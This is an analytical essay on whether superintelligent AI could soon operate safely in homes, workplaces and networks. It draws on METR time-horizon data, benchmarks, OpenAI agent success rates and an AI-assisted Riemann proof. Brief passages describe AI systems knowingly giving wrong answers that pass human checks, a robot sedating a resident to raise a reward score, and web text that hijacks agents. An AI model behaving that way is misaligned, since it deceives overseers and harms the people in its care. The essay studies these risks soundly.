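# Could general superintelligent AI operate safely in human environments in the near term?

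## What would it mean for a superintelligence to operate safely among people?

A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than the most capable humans. The term now nearly always refers to machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the usual definition, a mind that far outperforms humans at intellectual work "in virtually all domains of interest". Nobody has built one. The question here is whether somebody could do so in the near term, and whether it could then work in houses, offices, streets and computer networks without hurting the people there. The near term means the years to about 2035, with 2030 as the more demanding deadline.

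### What counts as a superintelligence

Breadth is the most important part of the definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) had earlier named general wisdom and social skills among the fields he had in mind. By that wording, a machine that proved theorems brilliantly but misread every conversation would not qualify. Nor would a large company or the scientific community, which can do things no single person can but fail at much that any person can do. Bostrom remarked, for example, that one cannot have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

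His book distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people do work that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with the task of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little quicker than one. Bostrom thought each form could eventually produce the others, so they differ in what they would be good at initially.

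A speed superintelligence with a robot body would spend much of its day waiting, because thinking fast does not make a kettle boil or a frail person cross a room any sooner. It would wait far less on a computer network, where other machines respond in milliseconds.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It usually means AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary widely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold at roughly the median person on most cognitive tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, plans for a system that equals or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building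 such machines, defines "full" AGI as performing essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no human can do. A claim that AGI is near or already here therefore means little unless the speaker specifies a definition.

Genewein and colleagues also define superintelligence in unusually concrete terms. Their system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would need a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 so that they cannot build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. A collective of millions of running copies may count as one system. Even this system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, since physics and the mathematics of computation limit any intelligence. Genewein and colleagues do not consider progress in robotics, so a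 system could meet their definition without having a body or being able to lift an object.

Superhuman skill in one field meets neither definition. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human but does nothing else. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) similarly describes AlphaGo as superhuman at the board game Go and not competent at anything else. Aguirre notes that a chess program may make moves no human could predict, but it will not generally do anything except play chess. This narrowness is an easily overlooked safety feature. People can live beside a machine whose next move they cannot predict if they know it will be a chess move. They do not have that assurance with a general system, because the kinds of things it may do are also hard to list in advance.

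### How present systems work

An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions, but a modern AI system is mostly a neural network, a mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They define a score for some task, let the network attempt it, calculate which small changes to the weights would raise the score, make those changes, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The trained network does the task well, but training usually provides no readable explanation of how it does so.

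A language model, the kind of system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. The text includes chemistry papers, court rulings, computer code and quarrels, so predicting all of it well takes many different abilities, some of which the developers neither planned nor expected.

Developers then refine the model by reinforcement learning. The system tries something, receives a score called a reward, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward may come from people who rate the answers or, if the task is verifiable, from an automatic check. A verifiable task is one whose result a computer can test quickly, such as a proof in a formal language or a program that must pass a set of tests. A system can practise tasks like these millions of times without human raters. Nobody has a comparable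 check for whether a nurse calmed a frightened patient, or whether a manager was right to leave a dispute alone. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring that researchers use to compare systems, have much the same limit, because they are easiest to build for tasks whose answers are easy to mark.

A language model by itself produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes the actions itself. Developers make one by connecting a model to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a robot arm, and adding software that returns the result of each action to the model so that it can choose the next. Aguirre describes a spectrum from passive tools to autonomous agents, according to how much a system does without outside direction. A superintelligence acting as an agent would affect people directly, and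 one that only answered questions would still affect them through whoever acted on the answers.

### Places that nobody built for machines

A human environment is one that people have not built or cleared for machines. It may be physical (a home, a street), social (a workplace) or digital (the open internet, a company's systems), and most jobs involve more than one of these.

*Challenges for Robot Manipulation in Human Environments* (Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara, 2007) describes how engineers adapt traditional factories to robots by controlling the lighting, using mechanical feeders to present each part in a known position, and usually keeping people out while the robot moves. The paper's list of what changes outside the factory is nearly two decades old but still applies, because it mostly describes houses rather than robots. Objects may be in cupboards, in sinks or upside down. Some are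 one of a kind or worn out of shape, and cloth, cables and liquids have no fixed shape. Pets wander through, and the surroundings change even while the robot stands still. A person can easily fetch a drink from a friend's refrigerator for the first time, even though every detail of the task is new.

Homes also differ from one another and change from day to day. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) lists shifting daylight, uneven floors, clutter, visitors and walking aids. Care homes are more standardised, but staff still move chairs and equipment between shifts. During the four-day household study in *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), one daughter fell ill, her mornings and bedtimes changed, and she practised the violin less, which was one of the activities the robot was meant to remind her about.

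In *Robot Manipulation in Human Environments*, Edsinger (2007) describes human environments as dynamic, hard to predict and beyond the engineer's control, but points out that they also offer a robot some advantages, including people who can help and everyday objects that share useful features.

However, a robot that knocks over an old man cannot start over the way a game-playing program can after losing. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists irreversible consequences and limited reaction time among the constraints that separate physical agents from digital ones, and gives an example. A robot is reaching for a red cup when its owner says she wants the blue one. After sending a command to cancel, the software must confirm that the arm has stopped and that the robot's body is in a suitable holding position before the next movement begins.

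A superintelligence would also have to be safe around bystanders, who, unlike a factory worker trained to know where the robot's cage ends, may be pedestrians, dinner guests or neighbours' children who never agreed to be near it. Collisions are not the only worry. In *Designing Robots for Families*, some parents were uneasy about having a robot in shared rooms because young children may undress there without warning.

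In social settings, the main difficulty is that many rules are unstated. Someone who asks for a desk to be cleared before a meeting does not add that the signed contract on it should be kept. Colleagues with unequal authority give conflicting instructions, and a remark that is harmless in one office can be a breach of confidence in another. A machine can also take on a social role that nobody assigned it. One participant in the family study was pleased when the robot reinforced her message about cooperation while she was making dinner, but other members of a household might think the machine was taking sides.

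Some mistakes are easier to undo in digital environments than in physical ones. People can often restore a deleted file from a backup, though they cannot recall a leaked password. The main difference is that AI systems on the open internet face adversaries. Few people in a living room want a robot to fail, but any web page or email may contain text written to hijack the AI systems that read it. Running many copies of an agent adds to the risk, because they usually all share the same weaknesses.

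### Mistakes and misdirected aims

A superintelligence operates safely among people if it causes serious harm no more often than they would accept. That rate is above zero, since people already live with the harm that cars, dogs and surgeons sometimes cause.

An AI system can cause serious harm by mistake, without foreseeing it. Shah and colleagues imagine an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. A system can also cause harm knowingly, against its developers' intent, because its aim is misdirected. Researchers call this misalignment, where alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers and users intend. In another example from Shah and colleagues, a system gives confident answers that pass human checks even though its own information shows they are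 wrong. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to cover a bias absorbed in training as well as anything resembling a plan, so the term doesn't imply malice.

Harm caused by a mistake can look identical to harm caused by training an AI toward the wrong goal. Suppose a care-home robot gives a resident a sedative she should not have had. It may have misread the label, or its developers may have trained it on a score for quiet nights, which sedatives would raise. Better vision would prevent the misreading, but it would only help a robot trained on that score find sedatives more reliably.

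Shah and colleagues recommend reducing mistakes by making systems more capable, checking each action automatically, introducing systems gradually and avoiding situations with extreme stakes. For misdirected aims, they recommend training under better oversight, backed by the precautions a security team would take against an untrusted insider. Greater capability has drawbacks here, because a system becomes harder to supervise as its abilities exceed its supervisor's. They also name misuse, in which a user deliberately directs the system to do harm, and structural risks, in which many people and systems interact badly with no single one at fault.

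They then set mistakes aside because, they argue, ordinary safety engineering makes severe harm from them much less likely. This is reasonable for their goal of preventing harm on the scale of humanity, but it does not apply in a kitchen, where a scalded child is serious harm and a mistake is the most likely cause.

### Four conditions

For a superintelligence to operate safely among people, somebody must first build it. It must be able to act competently in human environments, and it must act safely there. People must also be able to know that it is safe, with enough confidence to permit its use.

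Each of these is a separate achievement that needs its own evidence. A high score in mathematics helps show whether anyone can build such a system, but reveals almost nothing about whether it could dress a toddler or would report its own errors. Building a system is also separate from using it. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper in which Bostrom favours, under many of his assumptions, moving quickly to AGI capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

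A system can also be safe without anyone knowing that it is. Engineers in some industries address this with a safety case, which Shah and colleagues define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. They describe two such arguments for misuse, one that the system lacks the ability to do the harm and the other that its safeguards have held up under determined testing. A superintelligence would by definition lack few abilities, so the first, simpler argument would mostly be unavailable.

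All four conditions have to hold together, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. For example, someone who is 80% confident of each condition, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only about 41% confident that all four hold. The 80% figure is illustrative, not an estimate.

| Outcome (invented figures) | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds it | 0.2 | 20% |
| Somebody builds it, but it is not competent in human environments | 0.8 × 0.2 | 16% |
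| It is competent there, but not safe | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 13% |
| It is safe, but nobody can establish that well enough to permit its use | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 10% |
| All four conditions hold | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 41% |

This person is fairly confident at every step and still thinks the whole more likely to fail than to succeed.

That is not reassuring, because large-scale danger requires only the first two conditions, that a system exists and that it can act competently. On these figures, the chance of both is 64%. If confidence in safe operation falls from 80% to 50% and the other figures stay the same, the chance that all four conditions hold drops from 41% to 26%, and the chance of a competent, unsafe superintelligence rises from 13% to 32%. Doubts about whether anyone can build the system or whether it could cope with the world lower the estimated danger, while doubts about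 its safety raise it. A system could also be dangerous without being competent everywhere. One that couldn't work in a kitchen might still be very capable on a company's network, where it could do harm without a robot.

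## How do AI systems compare with human experts on measured tasks?

A system must reach the level of human experts before it can far exceed it, so the obvious evidence on the first of the four conditions is how present systems compare with skilled people. An ordinary test score is little help because 70% could be well above or well below what a specialist would get. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, avoids this problem by measuring tasks in hours of human work.

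### The time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe METR's method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people on most of them. These people had about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who completed it. One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking it was an eight-hour task.

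AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and software scores the results. Agents nearly always complete tasks that take people a few seconds, but they fail more often as tasks get longer. METR summarises this decline by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve used for yes-or-no outcomes, to each agent's success against the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one minute to two is the same size as the step from one hour to two, which suits tasks that range from one second to about 30 hours.

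The curve has a simple form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and p(t) is the agent's chance of completing it. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The slope is b. If b is large, the agent completes almost all tasks shorter than h and almost none that are longer. A smaller b makes success decline more gradually with task length, so the agent completes some very long tasks but also fails some short ones.

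The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found it was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take two hours for a person who knows the field but is new to the particular project. The agent itself may finish in minutes or run all night.

### From 50% success to 99%

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in March 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new systems, gives the model a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

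If the 16-hour figure is exact, h is 960 minutes. At 80% success, (t/h)^b must be 1/4, because 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Since t is 186 minutes at that point, b = ln 4 / ln(960/186), or about 0.84. At 99% success, (t/h)^b must be 1/99, so the task length t is about 4 minutes.

The 80% figure is uncertain. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts it at 4 hours, which makes b exactly 1 and the 99% point about 10 minutes.

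| Chance of success | Task length if the 80% horizon is 3 h 6 min | Task length if it is 4 h |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 3 h 6 min | 4 h |
| 90% | 1 h 11 min | 1 h 47 min |
| 95% | 29 min | 51 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 10 min |
| 99.9% | 16 s | 58 s |

The rows below the second are extrapolations that METR does not claim, and the 99% point is far beyond what the fitted data can support. One failure in a hundred attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of 4% or 5%, and METR does not have hundreds of attempts at tasks of each length. The formula also assumes that failures vanish as tasks get shorter, but real agents sometimes fail short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as misreading an instruction.

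The calculation is also fragile, because a longer 50% horizon can lower the 99% point. The reported 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" is a lower limit. If the true figure were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed at 3 hours 6 minutes, the curve would be flatter and the 99% point would drop to about 50 seconds. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The same calculation puts its 99% point at 7 seconds, which is hard to believe of a model that completed half of the tasks that take nearly five hours.

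Despite the bad arithmetic, the general point is right. Models can be trusted only with tasks much shorter than the headline figure, though nobody has measured how much shorter. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complains that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%.

He is right about the missing data, but a 50% success rate is not as low a bar as it sounds. Kwa and colleagues recorded 558 attempts by skilled people on the longer tasks in the original suite, and 286 of them (51%) succeeded. Some of those people may have given up early, so this is an imperfect measure of human ability. Still, the experts did not succeed every time either, so a model at its 50% horizon may be closer to them than that number suggests.

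### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The task length rose to 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, and about 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours.

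Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the suite in January and found about the same doubling time, 196 days, over the whole period, but only 89 days for models released since 2024. After a year, a horizon that doubles every seven months would be about three times longer, while one that doubles every 3.6 months would be ten times longer.

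METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports a doubling time of 3.6 months. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The main change is a set of new tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review account, describes continued exponential growth on tasks that software can score, with weaker results on tasks that call for judgment.

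METR needed longer tasks because its suite had few left that were hard enough for the best models. Measuring a model's horizon requires tasks that the model usually fails, and Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest. The 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated their human completion times rather than measured them. She still concluded that her own forecast had been too cautious. In January she had guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and within weeks a model had reached half of that.

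Other doubts concern the human side of the comparison. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, gives a rough idea of how much that could matter. METR's original method treats each task's human time as exactly known and ignores people's failed attempts. Counting the failures raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because the people who gave up would have needed longer. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

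The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every horizon moves the whole line up without making it steeper. ErnestScribbler describes one bias that could change the slope and can't be ruled out with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would seem to take less time than a typical engineer needs, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth.

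The trend is therefore more reliable than any single point on it, at least for tasks like METR's. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that those tasks differ from ordinary work. Software scores all of them, none involves dealing with another agent, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few are set up so that a single mistake ruins the attempt. They also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in a piece of software than the people who maintained it. A task that takes a capable newcomer 16 hours might therefore take a colleague who knows the code one to three hours.

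### Indexes, puzzles and the question of scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, covers more than software. It combines results from many benchmarks using a statistical model that estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so systems can be compared on one scale even if they were not tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, gave that OpenAI model a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier.

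Epoch estimates the trend at 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam notes that, as a rule of thumb, five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At that rate, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4, close to what METR found. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but it cannot show that either measure tracks ordinary work, and Naam cites company data to argue that neither does.

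ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the best score of any leading model was 0.50% at the launch in March. Six months later, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

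The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. For the lower score, the foundation used its Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model. The higher one came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, the running record that a model works from. A player with no instructions has to remember what it has already tried, so better handling of that record can plausibly make a large difference. The lower score is the one to use when comparing GPT-6 Astra with a rival. The higher one is a better guide to what a finished product could do, and people would be living alongside the product. (GPT-6 Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that its successor came out on 17 November.)

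A basic objection to these scales is that their intervals mean nothing. A rise from 0.5% to 30% on a test is not necessarily a smaller or larger improvement than a rise from 30% to 63%. Stretching or compressing parts of the Epoch index could make steady progress look like acceleration or a slowdown, even with every system in the same order.

The objection is correct for raw percentages. It is weaker against time horizons, because an hour is 60 times as long as a minute. But minutes of human work measure the task, so each doubling does not necessarily require the same improvement in the model.

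If the logistic curve fits and its slope b stays the same, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, 2^b, on tasks of any length. With Mythos Preview's slope of 0.84, that factor is about 1.8. A success rate of 50% on a task would rise to 64%, and a rate of 80% would rise to 88%.

Under the same assumptions, raising the success rate on a task from 50% to 99% takes nearly eight doublings of the time horizon. If each doubling takes four months, the first model to complete 16-hour tasks 99% of the time would arrive more than two and a half years after the first to complete them half the time. This estimate has all the weaknesses of the 99% extrapolation, and the slope has varied from model to model.

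The objection does rule out measuring the distance to superintelligence on any of these scales. None of them has a point marked "superintelligence", and a straight line on a chart cannot establish one. However, a claim that a system has done something no person had managed does not depend on the intervals between scores, and the best examples are in mathematics.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems whose answers a computer can check. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of 50 problems. Epoch AI, which maintains the set, later found errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers and issued a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), with 43 problems in the top tier. GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of these (97.6%), then solved the remaining one, which no AI system had solved before. *The last high wall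 of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The 5% and 97.6% scores come from different versions of the test, but corrections on that scale cannot explain most of the increase.

Somebody already knew the answers to those problems, but nobody knew the answer to the Navier-Stokes problem, which OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

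OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars and ran 10,000 agents on the problem, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Many people find the result credible, but it has no formal recognition yet. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem together, both using AI tools. Buckmaster said OpenAI reached its answer by the route they had been following. Critics also accuse OpenAI of drawing on unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. If Buckmaster is right, the agents may have carried out a human plan at great speed, which is a lesser achievement than finding one.

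The evidence is much better for the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If so, mathematicians have the tightest possible bound on how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found a proof with Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that false proofs appear every year and that this one came without a paper. Alpöge instead released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code.

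Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical arguments in steps that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks each step and accepts it only if it follows from the axioms and from what the code has already established. Claude makes mistakes, as every language model does, but nobody has to trust it, because the kernel should have rejected any mistaken step in the 17 million lines.

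That leaves a few ways for a computer-checked proof to mislead. The kernel might have a bug. The code might quietly assume something unproved, or prove an easier statement under the right name. The Lean and Mathlib communities looked into each of these and certified the proof on 21 November. (Mathlib is a shared library of theorems already proved in Lean.)

To guard against bugs, the communities ran several checkers from different developers and in different programming languages, since the same error is unlikely to occur in all of them. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology confirmed that all 175,187 modules of the code pass and that the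 main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the communities also found the statement to be identical to the definition of the hypothesis that Mathlib already contained. This last check depends most on people, because someone still has to read the definition and agree that it matches what Riemann meant, but the definition is short enough to read.

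This is very strong evidence that the theorem is true. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls the Lean check the closest thing to confirmation available for now, because the proof is too long for a person to read. The code also covers the generalised hypothesis for a related family, the Dirichlet L-functions.

Alpöge says he and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Near the end, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me". Sutherland told Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, that the work also builds on many earlier mathematicians and on the people who developed formal proof. We have only Alpöge's word for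 how he and Claude divided the work. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, nobody outside the company has published a record of the collaboration, and a valid proof does not show who had which idea.

Even if Claude's part was modest, a specialist working with an AI system did what specialists without one had failed to do for 167 years. Mathematics is therefore the clearest case of AI near or beyond expert level. The result does not show that Claude could have reached it alone, or that it could choose worthwhile problems as well as Alpöge does. The result was also hard to foresee. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic said in August that it was working on the hypothesis with Claude but did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

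Formal recognition will take longer. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Under its rules, it considers awarding the prize only after a proof has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two more years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the computer checks without finding an error and has released a draft explanation of the methods. However, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported on 25 November that there was still no complete account for human readers. Alpöge says he does not yet understand all of the proof himself.

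## Do the gains carry over to open-ended work?

Lean's kernel could accept or reject every step of Claude's Riemann proof, but no such checker exists for work in a hospital ward or a sales office. A superintelligence would have to be competent in places like these, so it matters whether skill at checkable problems carries over to work that nobody can check quickly.

### Why training favours work that is easy to check

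Reinforcement learning works best when rewards come quickly, often and for the right thing, as they do when tests check a program. Choosing a new research direction, an example from Newsroom America's account, is much harder to reward. The result may take a year to appear. By then many other decisions have affected it, so nobody can tell how much credit the first choice deserves. Nobody can rerun the year with a different choice to compare the results.

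Developers can use ratings from people, or from a second model with a marking scheme, as a substitute reward. The model being trained then learns to produce what graders like, but a research plan that impresses an expert in a ten-minute review may still be bad.

Open-ended ability may not always lag, though. A language model absorbs a lot about how people make decisions before reinforcement learning begins, and habits that help it fix software, such as checking one result before moving to the next, may also help it manage a budget, but how much carries over has to be measured. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program, finding security holes or making code run faster. They were significantly weaker where the work called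 for strategic judgment, stealth or a sense of what an adversary would do.

### The tasks OpenAI's researchers hand over

The most detailed figures on real work come from OpenAI, whose researchers use coding agents throughout the day. Its *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents finished a task without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

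Both the task lengths and the success rates are estimates. OpenAI described its method in September, in an earlier report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent classified the outcomes of researchers' requests, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably removed much of the open-ended work, where success is hardest to establish. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that data involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI has since updated the method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the September and November figures are not directly comparable.

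Success also varied widely by kind of work:

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models for users) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

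Agents did worst at inference code, which engineers can test, yet they managed 72% of colleagues' questions, which have no automatic check for a good answer. These figures do not fit a simple rule that checkable work goes well and other work goes badly. Size probably explains part of the difference, since an answer can be short, while inference code has to fit into a large system with many unwritten conventions.

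OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which may also explain some of the rise since March. Suppose staff delegated only monitoring and inference coding tasks, and agents' success rates stayed at 79% and 25% respectively. If monitoring grew from 20% to 39% of delegated tasks, overall success would rise from 36% to 46%.

Requests may instead have become harder, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. OpenAI's September report describes researchers delegating higher-level work as agents improved, and outside users have also become more ambitious. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. Comparing tasks of similar length only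 partly solves this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Still, the mix of tasks would have had to change a great deal to double success in one band and nearly triple it in the other, so agents probably did improve.

The figures cover very little high-level planning, which made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output in the September data. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste". The researchers attributed all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra to people. That had begun to change with GPT-6.2 Astra. Some researchers working on its first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights.

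Agents without taste can still be extremely useful. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. But TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. An OpenAI researcher has a good chance of catching them, but someone who asks an agent to sort out a parent's pension may miss them, so the same success rate would be more dangerous in a household.

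### Sixteen minutes or several hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from OpenAI's figures that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. He calculates that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of tasks only when the tasks are about 16 minutes long. For Google, he puts the length at about nine minutes, based on a chart Google DeepMind published with Gemini 4 Argon. He then uses the Epoch index to extrapolate METR's 80% horizon to the companies' models. This gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his real-world figures.

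An 80% success rate at 16 minutes seems hard to square with 46% at several hours, but METR's logistic curve can pass through both. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour band is about 2 hours 50 minutes, and the middle of the next band is about 5 hours 40 minutes. Fitting the curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives these results:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
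| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours (reported) | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours (reported) | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success (calculated) | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Task length at 80% success (calculated) | 13 min | 16 min |

The October curve reaches 80% at 16 minutes, the same as Naam's figure. The exact match is partly luck, because he adjusted his figure upwards and this calculation makes no adjustment. The curve is fairly flat, with a slope of 0.66, compared with 0.84 for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The agent can therefore be unreliable on half-hour tasks and still succeed fairly often on five-hour ones.

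The table also suggests that people can disagree about the same company's progress because they look at different success rates. The length at 50% success grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is not far behind METR's benchmark. The length at 80% hardly changed. Naam, using monthly data, also finds that the 80% length grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. But the 80% figures are fragile because the calculation included no short tasks. Changing the rate for the longer band by one percentage point moves the March figure to anywhere between 9 and 17 minutes, and the October figure to between 13 and 20.

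Naam's adjustment reasonably allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools, but there is no human success rate to compare with. Research often fails, and METR's skilled testers succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the longer benchmark tasks. Unless somebody measures how often OpenAI's researchers would succeed at the same work, 35% could be far below human performance or fairly close to it.

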